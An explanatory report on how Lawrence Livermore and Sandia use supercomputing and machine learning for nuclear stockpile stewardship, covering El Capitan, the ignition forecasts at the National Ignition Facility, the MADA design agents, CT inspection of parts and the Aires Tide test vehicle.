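# Machine learning for nuclear stockpile stewardship at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia

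## Keeping warheads without nuclear tests, and the El Capitan supercomputer

Stockpile stewardship is the US program that keeps nuclear warheads safe and reliable through simulation, experiment and inspection, without nuclear explosive tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, funds and oversees it. Three laboratories do the scientific work: Lawrence Livermore in California, Los Alamos in New Mexico, and Sandia, which has main sites in both states. They have relied on supercomputers for decades. Livermore and Sandia now also use machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples. Both say it speeds up their simulation, engineering and inspection. How much this matters for an aging warhead depends on what evidence the laboratories use to judge it without a test explosion.

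### How testing ended

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear explosive tests between 1945 and 1992, by the official count in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Some of the pressure to stop came from the Soviet Union, where Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to testing in October 1991. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed the halt and called on the United States to do the same. Members of both parties in Congress responded with a bill to stop US tests for a year. President George H. W. Bush signed a modified version "very reluctantly" in the autumn of 1992, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019). The last US test, Divider, had taken place in Nevada on 23 September. Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, recalled thirty years later that few people had expected the nine-month moratorium to last (*NNSA Administrator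 Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary of the Divider*, 2022).

The US moratorium on nuclear tests has lasted, but it now depends on presidential policy, which successive administrations have maintained. A 1992 law barred underground tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so. President Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. In October and November 2025 President Trump made statements suggesting that tests could resume, and that December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear what change of policy, if any, would follow.

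Under the old system, designers could build a device, explode it and learn from the result. Stewardship, which dates from a Clinton directive of 1993, puts four kinds of evidence in place of the explosion. *Advanced Simulation and Computing*, the fiscal 2025 plan of the NNSA program (ASC) that pays for the weapons codes and supercomputers, names them:

- Simulation codes calculate how a weapon behaves.
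- Experiments supply measurements without a nuclear explosion. Some use high explosives, some use lasers, and some, the "subcritical" ones, stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.
- Surveillance means inspecting warheads from the stockpile for signs of change.
- Records of past nuclear tests give the codes something real to match, and the laboratories still put their models up against them, as Defense Daily notes.

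The first three can grow. The United States carried out 34 subcritical experiments between the start of the moratorium and May 2024. But the test archive closed in 1992 and describes warheads as they were then.

### Who answers for what

Livermore and Los Alamos are each responsible for the nuclear explosive package, the part that produces the nuclear explosion, in the warheads they designed. Sandia handles the non-nuclear parts and makes the whole weapon work with its missile or aircraft. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s unique role in nuclear deterrence*, managers describe the job as lead systems integrator, with no design authority over the package. They work to an "always/never" standard, which means the weapon must always work when authorized and never otherwise.

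Certification, one of two formal judgments the laboratories make, is a finding that a new or refurbished warhead meets its requirements. Livermore is working on three such warheads. The W80-4, a refurbished warhead for an air-launched cruise missile, should have its first production unit in September 2027. The W80-5, for a sea-launched cruise missile, was still at the stage of feasibility studies and design options in fiscal 2025. The W87-1, which is still in engineering development and due in fiscal 2033, will replace the aging W78 and will be the first modern warhead made entirely of new parts. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) predicts that better design and assessment tools "will enable" certification of the W87-1 without a nuclear explosive test.

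Each year the directors of the three laboratories judge whether existing warheads remain safe and reliable, and whether any problem calls for a nuclear test. Congress requires these assessments and one from the head of US Strategic Command. They go to the president and Congress through the secretaries of energy and defense. In fiscal 2025 Livermore completed its thirtieth annual assessment, which covered the B83, W80-1 and W87-0. Livermore and Los Alamos also formally reviewed each other's weapons that year.

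Assessment and certification are easily confused. NNSA's own newsletter, *Quarterly Highlights* (2025), uses the phrase "Annual Assessment Review certification". But evidence that a computing method helped with one judgment does not necessarily apply to the other. An assessor can draw on years of inspections of the actual weapon, while someone certifying a newly made warhead has to predict how new parts will behave and has fewer of them to examine.

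### Simulations, ensembles and surrogates

Both judgments rely on simulation, and its terms are easier to learn from an everyday example. Suppose a car maker wants to know how a new model will fare in a crash. Its engineers write a simulation that divides the car into millions of small cells and calculates how each one bends from instant to instant. One run takes a day. The steel in a real car never has exactly the thickness on the drawing, so the engineers run the simulation 500 times with slightly different thicknesses, speeds and angles, and call the set of runs an *ensemble*.

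*Uncertainty quantification* means estimating how far a prediction may be wrong, and from which causes. Suppose the cabin shrinks by 4 to 9 centimeters across the ensemble. If most of that range disappears when the engineers hold the steel's thickness fixed, then uncertainty about the thickness causes most of the uncertainty in the prediction. This analysis takes a lot of computing, since with plain random sampling, halving the statistical error requires four times as many runs. Sandia's Dakota software reduces the computing needed by combining runs of a detailed simulation with runs of faster, rougher ones, and NNSA reports improvements of up to a hundredfold from such methods.

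The engineers also train a neural network, called a *surrogate model*, on the 500 finished runs until it closely reproduces the simulation's results. It can then estimate the result for a thickness and speed that nobody simulated, in a fraction of a second. Its estimates can be trusted only near the conditions the ensemble covered, so a surrogate trained on head-on crashes can't be relied on to predict what happens when a car rolls over.

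In *verification*, engineers check that the code solves its equations correctly, for example by giving it a problem about a bending beam that they can also solve by hand. In *validation*, they check that the equations match the real world, for example by crashing a real car and comparing the result with the simulation.

The end of nuclear testing limits how a weapons laboratory can validate its simulations. It can check parts of a simulation against new experiments, but for the full nuclear explosion it has only records of past tests. A car maker that doubts its simulation, by contrast, can crash another car.

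### El Capitan

NNSA bought the El Capitan supercomputer for this work. It sits at Livermore, which shares it with Los Alamos and Sandia. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it around AMD processors, and it cost $600 million, according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows*. Livermore unveiled it in November 2024. It moved to the classified network at the end of March 2025 and entered full classified production that September.

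Most supercomputers pair general-purpose chips (CPUs) with graphics chips (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Each kind usually has its own memory, so programs lose time copying data between the two. El Capitan's processor, AMD's MI300A, puts both on one package with shared memory. In *The Road to El Capitan*, Auten and Epperly present this design as a main source of the machine's efficiency. El Capitan has more than 44,000 of these processors in 11,136 nodes, a node count given in Sandia National Laboratories' *Stewardship beats spectatorship*.

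A headline speed for El Capitan means little without knowing the kind of work it measures. The peak is 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 quintillion calculations a second, but no real program reaches it. On the standard ranking test, which solves a huge system of linear equations, El Capitan first sustained 1.742 exaflops and later 1.809. On a second test, which is closer to everyday scientific work because it strains the memory more, it reached 17.41 petaflops in June 2025, about 0.6 percent of the peak. On a third, which allows the less precise arithmetic common in AI, it reached 16.7 exaflops.

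El Capitan is no longer the world's fastest supercomputer. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) ranking put LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, first at 2.198 exaflops. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that El Capitan remained second on the November list. Its rank hardly matters for stewardship, but its speed relative to Sierra, Livermore's previous machine, does. Sierra's peak was 125 petaflops, less than a twentieth of El Capitan's.

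Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified companion, has the same design at a tenth of the scale and a peak of 288 petaflops. Researchers use it for open science, including energy and particle physics.

### Three uses for the speed

*Scaling El Capitan* (Hill, 2025) is a talk by the head of the team that prepared the laboratories' codes for the machine. Hill says NNSA needed a computer this large for better physics, higher resolution in three dimensions, and large ensembles for uncertainty quantification and AI training.

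Rob Neely, who runs weapon simulation and computing at Livermore, told reporters in November 2024 that El Capitan would let the laboratory include effects such as manufacturing imperfections and "abnormal and hostile environments" in its simulations. Including more effects improves the physics, but each one adds calculations to every cell of the simulation.

A two-dimensional simulation can treat an object as identical all the way round, like a vase, but it then cannot represent a flaw on one side. A three-dimensional simulation can, but it needs more computation. Its resolution is the size of its cells. Halving their width gives eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the run takes about sixteen times as much computation. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory states that El Capitan can run 3,000 standard-resolution 3D problems in a day, or 170 high-resolution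 ones. It does not publish the cell size for either, but the ratio of nearly 18 to 1 is close to what halving the cell width once would produce.

These uses compete for computing time. By the same figures, each high-resolution run takes the place of about 18 ensemble members, so designers must choose between simulating one case in more detail and learning how much the cases differ. A bigger machine makes this tradeoff less severe. Hill describes a fluid-mixing calculation with 97.5 billion cells, the largest problem that could run on Sierra, where it took 4,096 nodes. On El Capitan it runs twice as fast on 2,048 nodes. El Capitan can run five such calculations at once, for about ten times Sierra's output, so a calculation of this size can now be one of many in an ensemble.

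Ensembles of simulations can also train neural networks, which usually need thousands of examples or more, with inputs that vary in a controlled way. Nuclear tests could not have supplied these, since there were only 1,054 in 47 years, of many different devices. El Capitan can run nearly three times as many 3D simulations in a day, with inputs the designers choose. The same runs that quantify uncertainty can train a surrogate, which can then estimate results for combinations of inputs that nobody has computer time to simulate.

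What such training cannot do is repair the simulation. For a given set of inputs, let *y* be what would really happen, *f* the simulation's answer and *g* the surrogate's. Then

*y* − *g* = (*y* − *f*) + (*f* − *g*).

A larger ensemble shrinks the second bracket, the gap between simulation and surrogate, but not the first, the gap between reality and simulation. Only real-world measurements provide information about the first gap, and measurements of full nuclear explosions ended with the Divider test in 1992.

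The tsunami forecast that won El Capitan's users the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, shows how doing the heavy computing in advance can make later predictions much faster. Before the machine closed to open research, a team from Livermore and two universities simulated how movements of the ocean floor turn into waves. Using those stored results, the system can predict wave heights from seafloor sensor readings in under 0.2 seconds, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), and the forecasting tool can run on much smaller computers. The fast step solves a statistical problem rather than using a trained neural network, but it saves time in the same way a surrogate does. Unlike predictions about warheads, the forecasts can also be tested against new real events, whenever a tsunami crosses the sensors.

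### AI work done, and AI work announced

Before El Capitan was delivered, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) said the machine's purpose was to run ensembles of detailed 3D simulations to quantify uncertainties. Brad Wallin, who directs Livermore's weapons program, said in a 2026 interview that AI "wasn't actually the driving need" and that exploring it on the machine is "something we're just jumping into now" (SIGNAL Media, *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*). He also said El Capitan has already had a big effect on design and assessment. His comments suggest that the gains so far come mostly from faster simulation.

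Most of the AI work that Livermore reports as done or under way on El Capitan is not about the stockpile. During the open period, one team predicted the structures of more than 41 million proteins, a standard task for neural networks. Hill described a fusion project called ICECap, in which a machine learning algorithm uses the results of one batch of simulations to choose the designs for the next. MADA, a design assistant built on a language model, also sends fusion simulations to El Capitan or Tuolumne (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Improving a fusion target does not establish anything about a warhead, although fusion experiments do supply data for weapons work.

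The clearest public account of El Capitan's use on the stockpile itself is about the 2025 annual assessment. Livermore's designers ran ensembles of 3D simulations at medium resolution and several more at high resolution, and NNSA says the quick turnaround gave the assessment team timely insights. The account does not mention machine learning.

Most statements linking El Capitan, AI and the stockpile are about the future. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) announced that the machine "will provide" the power to run simulations together with machine learning tools for stewardship. At the dedication in January 2025, the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, said one could "imagine in the future" AI deciding what the next experiment should be. Hill lists "AI training" as a reason for buying the machine but reports no surrogate trained for a warhead. By February 2026, Lawrence Livermore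 National Laboratory (2026) was reporting current use of AI tools in each area its warhead programs depend on, including 3D weapons simulations on El Capitan, but it gave no example for those simulations. Aires Tide, which NNSA (2026) says it developed with AI and high-performance computing, followed four months later, but it is a proof-of-concept flight test vehicle.

Classification surely explains some of this thinness. The public learns how many runs fit in a day and which warheads the assessment covered, but not which inputs the designers varied, how widely the results spread, how well the codes reproduce the old tests, or whether a surrogate replaced any simulation that the directors relied on. NNSA has said nothing about machine learning in the 2025 assessment, which could mean that none was used or that its use was not cleared for release. In *Project Genesis at LLNL*, the watchdog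 group Tri-Valley CAREs notes that about 89 percent of Livermore's requested funding for fiscal 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities, and infers that most of the lab's AI work is too. That is a fair guess, but it doesn't show whether the AI work is effective. To judge that, outsiders have to look at the unclassified research, where Livermore publishes its methods and sometimes its errors.

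## Livermore: predicting and designing fusion experiments with machine learning

Livermore's best-documented use of machine learning is in laser fusion. In late November 2022, a team there calculated the chance that a coming experiment would reach ignition, that is, release more fusion energy than the laser delivers to the target. On 5 December, the experiment became the first anywhere to do so. The team has since explained its method in talks and papers, and has given at least three different figures for the chance it calculated.

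### The National Ignition Facility

The experiment took place at Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF), where 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The hot walls give off X-rays, which blast away the outer layer of a small diamond capsule. The recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward and squeezes the deuterium and tritium fuel inside until these two heavy forms of hydrogen fuse.

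Weapons scientists want these shots because a burning capsule reproduces, on a tiny scale, some of the conditions of a nuclear explosion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a shot on 1 October 2025 that exposed gram-sized plutonium samples to neutrons to learn how well the plutonium would hold up in a hostile nuclear environment. Some of it came from an old W87-0 warhead and some from a part newly made for the W87-1. Other NIF experiments measure the temperature of plutonium under extreme pressure, which matters for weapon performance.

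Fusion shots are hard to predict, partly because NIF fires only about ten to two dozen full-scale ones a year. Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* that NIF's instruments capture only part of what happens in each shot, and that two shots of the same design can give very different results. Kelli Humbird, who leads the forecasting group, explained in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* that simulations simplify the physics to keep the computing manageable, and can add errors of their own.

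### How CogSim works

Livermore uses machine learning to combine simulations with experimental data, an approach it calls cognitive simulation, or CogSim. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) set out the steps in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, presented at a workshop in Vienna.

The team starts with about 30,000 simulations of the imploding capsule, varying eight inputs. Three inputs describe the strength and timing of the X-rays, and a fourth describes the amount of especially penetrating X-rays. Three more describe how unevenly the X-rays push on the capsule. A harder push on one side makes it drift, and a harder squeeze around the middle leaves it sausage-shaped. The last input is mix, the contamination of the fuel by capsule material. The simulations cover the possible combinations sparsely, since a grid with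 just four values for each input would need 65,536 runs.

The team then trains a neural network on these runs to act as a surrogate model. The network uses the eight inputs to estimate seven quantities that NIF can measure, including the number of neutrons, the fuel temperature and the moment when fusion peaks.

With the surrogate in hand, the team can work backward from a real shot's measurements to what went wrong in it. It uses Bayesian inference, which begins with a range of plausible inputs and gives more weight to those that reproduce the measurements. For inputs *x* and data *d*,

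*p*(*x* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *x*) × *p*(*x*).

Here *p*(*x*) is how plausible the inputs seemed before the shot, and *p*(*d* | *x*) is how probable the measurements would be if those inputs were true. Exploring the possibilities takes about a million evaluations, more than thirty times the size of the ensemble, so only the surrogate is fast enough. The result is a spread of possible causes, because different combinations of faults can produce much the same measurements.

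Livermore next set out to learn how much these faults vary. On 8 August 2021, NIF had produced a record 1.35 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from 1.9 MJ of laser light, about 70 percent of what ignition requires. Livermore repeated the shot three times. None of the repeats produced more energy than the original, and they showed how sensitive the design was to small differences in the capsule and the laser. The team inferred the inputs for all four shots and pooled them in a statistical model of how much each input varies from shot to shot and which inputs vary together.

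In September 2022 NIF began a new campaign with 2.05 MJ of laser energy. Human designers led by Annie Kritcher developed the target using conventional simulations and chose a thicker capsule wall. Machine learning was used afterward to estimate how well the design would hold up under real conditions.

A forecast like this may have to be ready in two weeks, too little time to run another 30,000 simulations. So the team ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, at carefully selected points, and used them to retrain its surrogate for the old design. Retraining a model built on plentiful data with a small amount of data from a related problem is called transfer learning.

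Finally, the team slightly adjusted the variation it had learned from the old design and ran it through the retrained surrogate. This gave a probability distribution over yields, and the total probability above 2.05 MJ was the chance of ignition. Kruse, Kur and colleagues date the main batch of simulations to October 2022, weeks before the shot (*Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*).

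Unlike an ordinary surrogate, CogSim uses real shots to correct the simulation, but it attributes the disagreements between them to the eight inputs. If the code gets some other physics wrong, the inference may wrongly attribute the error to mix or asymmetry. The forecast is then accurate only if the same false explanation happens to fit the next design. The method also assumes that a new target will have roughly the same faults as the old one. Four shots provide very little data on how eight inputs vary together, so expert judgment, which Gaffney and colleagues list among the ingredients, has to supply some of the missing information.

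### Which forecast came before the shot

The December shot released 3.15 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser light, a gain of about 1.5. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* quotes the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, telling reporters the following week that the pre-shot predictions had indicated a "better than 50% chance". An early article by the laboratory gives the exact figure as 50.2 percent. The best-known figure was published much later, in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (2025), a *Science* paper by Brian Spears and colleagues.

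| Account | Chance of ignition, December 2022 design | Chance of ignition, August 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| LLNL, early article | 50.2% | 17.3% |
| Kustowski and colleagues, November 2023 | 48% | 7% |
| Spears and colleagues, August 2025 | more than 70% (74% in Gizmodo) | 0.5% |

Researchers did predict ignition days before the experiment, as LLNL said when it announced the paper, but they almost certainly put the chance at about 50 percent. In their abstract, Spears and colleagues instead present the figure of more than 70 percent as a prediction made before the experiment. According to the early article, the team finished its analysis in late November and showed the graphs to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot, with the chance of ignition "just a shade over 50%". Kruse and colleagues also give approximately 50 percent, and according to an Imperial College London notice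 for a talk on the work, the forecast was around 50 percent a week before the shot.

Humbird, a coauthor of the *Science* paper, told Gizmodo that the difference came from later changes to the model's physics, which raised the figure from 50 to 70 percent. These numbers match the probabilities of ignition. Gizmodo describes the change as a gain in "accuracy", but a single shot can't show that a model is 70 percent accurate. So the 74 percent comes from a revised model, and its makers already knew the result of the shot.

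The figure for the 2021 design changed even more, from about one chance in six to one in 200. Better physics may justify both revisions. But the 2021 design never ignited and the new one did. Between the early article and the *Science* paper, both figures moved toward results that were already known, so the changes aren't evidence that the model predicts well.

The gap between 50.2 and 48 percent is too small to matter scientifically, but the lower figure conflicts with one of the team's claims. Spears recalled that before the shot the model had, for the first time, predicted that ignition was "more likely than not". The 2023 figure of 48 percent makes it slightly less likely than not.

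### Testing the forecasts

One success says little about which of these figures is right. A model that gave the shot a 74 percent chance made the success only about 1.5 times as likely as a model that gave it 50 percent (0.74 / 0.50 = 1.48). Someone who had found the two models equally believable should now favor the first by about 60 to 40. If the true chance were 74 percent, it would typically take about 25 shots of the same design for the results to favor the right model by 20 to 1. That is at least a year of full-scale shots at NIF, which doesn't devote a year to one design.

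The shot is better evidence against a pessimistic forecast. A forecaster who gave the new target the same 7 percent chance as the old one would have done about seven times worse than the CogSim team. The team correctly judged that the new design was much more robust than its predecessor.

Predicting the yield is a stricter test than predicting a yes or no. According to the LLNL article, the team projected two to three times the 2021 record, or about 2.7 to 4.1 MJ, and the actual yield of 3.15 MJ falls inside that range. The projection seems high given that the model's estimated chance of exceeding 2.05 MJ was only even. The two predictions are consistent if the distribution was skewed, with good shots yielding around 3 MJ and a long tail of lower yields from shots spoiled by some fault.

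Livermore's own researchers were cautious at the time. Humbird said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model" and hoped to repeat the exercise through 2023. Spears said the techniques "still have much to prove".

By November 2023, Kustowski and colleagues were reporting that later shots with the 2.05 MJ design had "validated the predictions". They plotted the shots against the model's most probable region but did not say how many landed in it. That region is supposed to hold half the probability, so the team would have overstated its uncertainty if nearly every shot landed inside, and understated it if few did.

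The same talk included forecasts for three designs that NIF had not yet tried:

| Design | Chance of ignition | Middle half of predicted yields |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 2.8 to 7.3 MJ |
| B | 93% | 6.0 to 9.9 MJ |
| C | 74% | 1.9 to 8.6 MJ |

NIF's yields have since risen, reaching 5.2 MJ in February 2024 and 8.6 MJ in April 2025, the second from 2.08 MJ of laser light. Two other shots in 2025 produced 2.4 MJ in June and 3.6 MJ in October. Livermore has not said that the April target was one of the three designs, so the result can't be counted as a successful prediction for design B. Livermore's annual report gives no forecast for any of the 2025 shots and covers only the notable ones, so it can't be used to work out the failure rate needed to test the predicted probabilities. Livermore appears to have published no comparison of forecasts with results for 2026 either.

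The April 2025 shot shows that yields still vary widely from shot to shot. It repeated a target design that had earlier produced 5 MJ, and Livermore attributes the jump in yield to a better-made target and better laser delivery. Livermore has since lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 MJ to 1.9 MJ while it refurbishes worn equipment around the final optics, so forecasts for shots at 2.05 MJ no longer apply directly.

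### From forecasting targets to designing them

Humbird's group now uses its model of shot-to-shot variation to search for new targets as well as to judge existing ones. ICECap, the El Capitan fusion project that Hill described, runs a small ensemble of simulations for each candidate and applies the faults the team has learned to expect. Humbird, Kustowski and colleagues write in *Inertial Confinement Fusion on El Capitan* that they are looking for a target that keeps its high yield despite these faults, and that they intend to test it at NIF. Neural networks also speed up the computationally demanding atomic physics in the simulations.

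*LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, August 2025) reports on MADA, Livermore's multi-agent design assistant, which automates more of the designer's work. MADA consists of several AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose each step and other software to carry it out. In a demonstration described by NEI Magazine, someone gave MADA a hand-drawn diagram of a capsule and a request in plain language. MADA wrote the complete input for MARBL, a Livermore physics code, and ran thousands of simulations with varied capsule shapes to arrive at a new target design. Jon Belof, who leads the project, said such agents could in principle let designers pursue hundreds or thousands of concepts at once, instead of the current three or four.

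*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes how MADA works. One agent plans, another edits the simulation's input, a third runs the jobs on the supercomputer, and a fourth analyzes the results and proposes new designs. MADA first runs about 3,000 simulations of capsules with different layer thicknesses and trains a surrogate model on them. The language model then uses plots from the surrogate to choose which thicknesses to try next, 20 designs at a time. In the published example, none of the first-round designs burned, but by the ninth round all of the designs passed the ignition threshold.

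This ignition occurred in a surrogate of a simulation, and the search varied only the thickness of the layers, not the asymmetry and mix that spoil real shots. Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary optimization software would also have succeeded. They see flexibility as MADA's advantage, because a designer can state a goal in plain language and change it along the way. They write that using such a system to design NIF experiments would still require calibration to real data, uncertainty quantification and validation. They suggest transfer learning, which CogSim used, as one way to incorporate the experimental data.

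In *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems*, Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) gave MADA simpler problems about instabilities that break up the boundary between two materials and can ruin an implosion. In one test, MADA tried 40 designs in about 40 minutes, work that the researchers say typically takes an expert days. In another, which used a surrogate, five separate runs all found the best way to minimize the instability. When asked to maximize it, MADA found a good solution but not the best one.

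The largest test used 1,800 simulations to look for designs that reduce mixing between a heavy fluid and a light one. After a first batch of 200, MADA proposed refining the two best designs and also swapping the pattern of ripples between them. One swap produced a worse design. The other took only 60 runs and produced the best design, with 27 percent less mixing than any in the first batch. The two refinements used 1,420 runs and reduced mixing by about 17 percent. Menon and colleagues didn't give a conventional optimizer the same problem, so the test shows that the agents can run a large campaign sensibly, but not that they search better than existing methods. Early trials without human supervision wasted computing time on badly conceived runs, and a person now approves each follow-on study before it starts.

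By July 2026, LLNL was offering MADA on the code-sharing site GitHub as a general platform for building AI agents, according to its *MADA Setup Reference Card* (2026). But neither MADA paper reports a physical experiment, and Livermore's annual report describes the target that began as a sketch but does not mention a shot at it. On the public evidence, NIF has not yet fired at a target that MADA designed.

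## Sandia: inspecting parts and designing a flight test vehicle

Sandia uses machine learning to inspect parts. More recently, AI helped it design a flight test vehicle, which has flown, though only at a reduced size. Both uses suit an engineering laboratory whose job as integrator is to make many separately built parts work together. Aerospace America reports that about 62 percent of Sandia's 16,900 employees are engineers.

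Laura McGill, who became Sandia's director in May 2025, previously oversaw its warhead modernization programs and held senior engineering posts at the missile maker Raytheon. At her first press conference she stressed systems integration and digital engineering, in which designers, analysts and manufacturers work from shared computer models. She also called AI "a Manhattan Project moment for us", echoing Energy Secretary Chris Wright. *Efficiency first* (Buntz, 2025) reports that she singled out two AI efforts. One is SandiaAI Chat, an internal chatbot based on ChatGPT technology. It runs in Sandia's own part of Microsoft's cloud, so neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives what employees type. The other uses AI to suggest new alloys for nuclear weapons and other programs. McGill described AI's risks as "manageable".

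In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Sandia National Laboratories currently groups its AI work under three headings: scientific machine learning, computing co-design and secure AI. Scientific machine learning applies learned models to problems in physics and engineering. Co-design means developing computer hardware and software together, and Sandia's experiments with new hardware include machines whose circuits imitate neurons. An example from a 2019 talk by Sandia's Matthew Smith, *Machine Learning (ML) Infrastructure and Applied Research for Nuclear Deterrence*, shows why secure AI is needed. A neural network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After someone added a faint pattern to the pixels, it identified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. An inspection system with this weakness could pass a bad part and report near certainty.

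### Judging each part as built

Manufacturers often test a sample of parts from a lot, sometimes to destruction, and accept or reject the whole lot based on the result. When lots are small, the result depends heavily on chance. If 5 parts in a lot of 100 are faulty, a random sample of 10 will contain none of them 58 percent of the time. A larger sample catches more faults, but it leaves fewer parts to use if the test destroys them.

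In 2019 Sandia was developing a way to judge every part individually. As Smith described it, the process starts with a CT scanner, which takes X-ray images from many angles and combines them into a 3D picture made of voxels, the 3D counterparts of pixels. Each scanner produced about two terabytes of data a week.

Software then has to assign each voxel to a material or to empty space. This step, called segmentation, turns a gray picture into a shape that engineers can simulate. Sandia adapted V-Net, a neural network that other researchers had built for medical scans. Sandia had been limited to a block of 64 by 64 by 128 voxels, or about half a million. The improved version could handle 2,000 voxels in each direction, or 8 billion, the scanner's full resolution.

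Rare features make the training harder. If a defect fills one voxel in 10,000, a network that never reports it is still right 99.99 percent of the time. Sandia therefore weighted the choice of training examples and the penalties for mistakes. For a voxel whose true label is *c*, the penalty is

−*w*(*c*) log *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the probability the network gave to the true label. Making the weight *w*(*c*) larger for rare labels stops the network from scoring well by ignoring them.

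V-Net learns from scans that people have already labeled, so it is little help with defects so rare that there are few examples to label. For these defects, Sandia tried AnoGAN, a method first used on images of the retina. Researchers train a network only on normal images until it can generate convincing new ones. The software then compares a real scan with the closest image the network can generate and marks where the two differ. In Smith's examples, AnoGAN picked out voids and stray particles.

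An unusual feature may be harmless, so the last step simulates the real part, with its actual shape and flaws, to calculate how that unit would perform. Errors carry over between steps, so a misplaced boundary in the segmentation gives the simulated part the wrong thickness.

When Smith gave his talk, the segmentation software was finding gross defects and Sandia was moving it toward production use, but detecting fine defects still needed research. He gave no rates for missed defects or false alarms, and Sandia would need both before it could safely give up lot testing. Sandia would also need to test some of the scanned parts to failure and compare the results with the simulations.

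Sandia has since worked on several of these steps. A 2021 paper in the journal *Additive Manufacturing*, which the laboratory features among its AI publications, used computer vision to predict how 3D-printed replacements for foam respond to compression. Sandia researchers have also announced a method of processing 3D images for use in simulations.

Smith hoped the scans would also reveal aging. Inspectors can compare a scan of a new part with a scan of the same numbered unit taken years later. CT maps how strongly each spot absorbs X-rays, so it is better at finding cracks, gaps and shifted pieces than at finding chemical changes that barely alter density.

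Livermore describes a camera system that inspects parts while they are being made by direct ink writing, a type of 3D printing that builds a part from thin filaments. The system photographs each layer, finds the center line of every filament and measures its width, whatever direction it runs. Livermore demonstrated the system on a full-size component too large for conventional CT. The cameras can catch a fault before the next layer covers it, and the laboratory hopes that printers will eventually correct such faults as they work. But the images record only the geometry of a fresh layer, while CT can be used to examine the finished part and re-examine it years later.

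### How the laboratories made Aires Tide

Aires Tide is an 11-foot, cone-shaped flight test vehicle built to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would encounter on the way to its target. Sandia led the project, according to Automation World's *DOE And Defense Department Highlight Automated Manufacturing For Faster U.S. Defense Production* (2026). Its partners were Livermore, Los Alamos and the Kansas City National Security Campus, an NNSA manufacturing plant. Aires Tide is not a weapon, and Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026) describes it as a concept demonstrator that is "not for production".

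The team used AI to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including the positions of sensors and power connections, and to help improve how the vehicle handles heat and stress. Daniel Turner, who led the work at Sandia, explained the method in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. His team connected an AI model to its simulation tools, much as MADA does for fusion. An engineer might ask for a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without letting it heat up. The AI would run simulations, compare the results and present several options. The physics still came from the simulations, and the AI saved the engineers the work of setting up and comparing the runs.

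In *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, says the AI was a commercial frontier model that the laboratories licensed with guardrails configured for national security work. They ran it on classified computers with no connection to outside networks. SIGNAL Media lists the model as "OpenAI Version 3", which presumably means OpenAI's o3.

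Livermore optimized the payload with AI and contributed simulation expertise. The team modeled heat flow and vibration on El Capitan. Los Alamos provided Venado, a supercomputer optimized for AI, but public accounts give few details of its other work. The Kansas City plant printed the final vehicle. According to KCNSC, the plant had previously made a test vehicle that flew on a Los Alamos rocket in June 2025.

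The first full prototype, in January 2026, was made of carbon fiber composite. For the final version the team chose Inconel, a heat-resistant alloy of nickel, chromium and iron. The plant used laser powder bed fusion, in which a laser melts metal powder layer by layer. To fit the cone into the printer, the team divided it into seven sections that nested inside one another like paper cups. The printer made all seven at once in less than six days, and the team separated and assembled them. Turner's team had found that outside companies couldn't print the body at the size and speed the team needed.

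### The drop tests

NNSA (2026) announced two successful flight tests of Aires Tide in May, in which scientists dropped "the vehicle" from 32,000 feet over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The announcement did not mention that the tested vehicles were smaller than the one it was announcing. Sandia Lab News describes a 19 May drop of a half-scale version from a hydrogen balloon, and Turner's team told SIGNAL Media that it had flown two smaller versions and recovered one. The 11-foot Inconel vehicle went on display on the National Mall in Washington in June and later at a manufacturing trade show.

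The tests showed that the team could build a printed vehicle that flew stably, had working controls and sent its data by radio. The team can use the sensors' measurements of shock and vibration to improve its next design. Earlier ground tests had taken place in Sandia's wind tunnels.

The balloon drops were too slow to test whether the AI-designed structure would protect its payload from the heat of re-entry, one of the main problems the AI worked on. Even without air resistance, an object falling 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 meters a second, while the warhead of a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at several kilometers a second.

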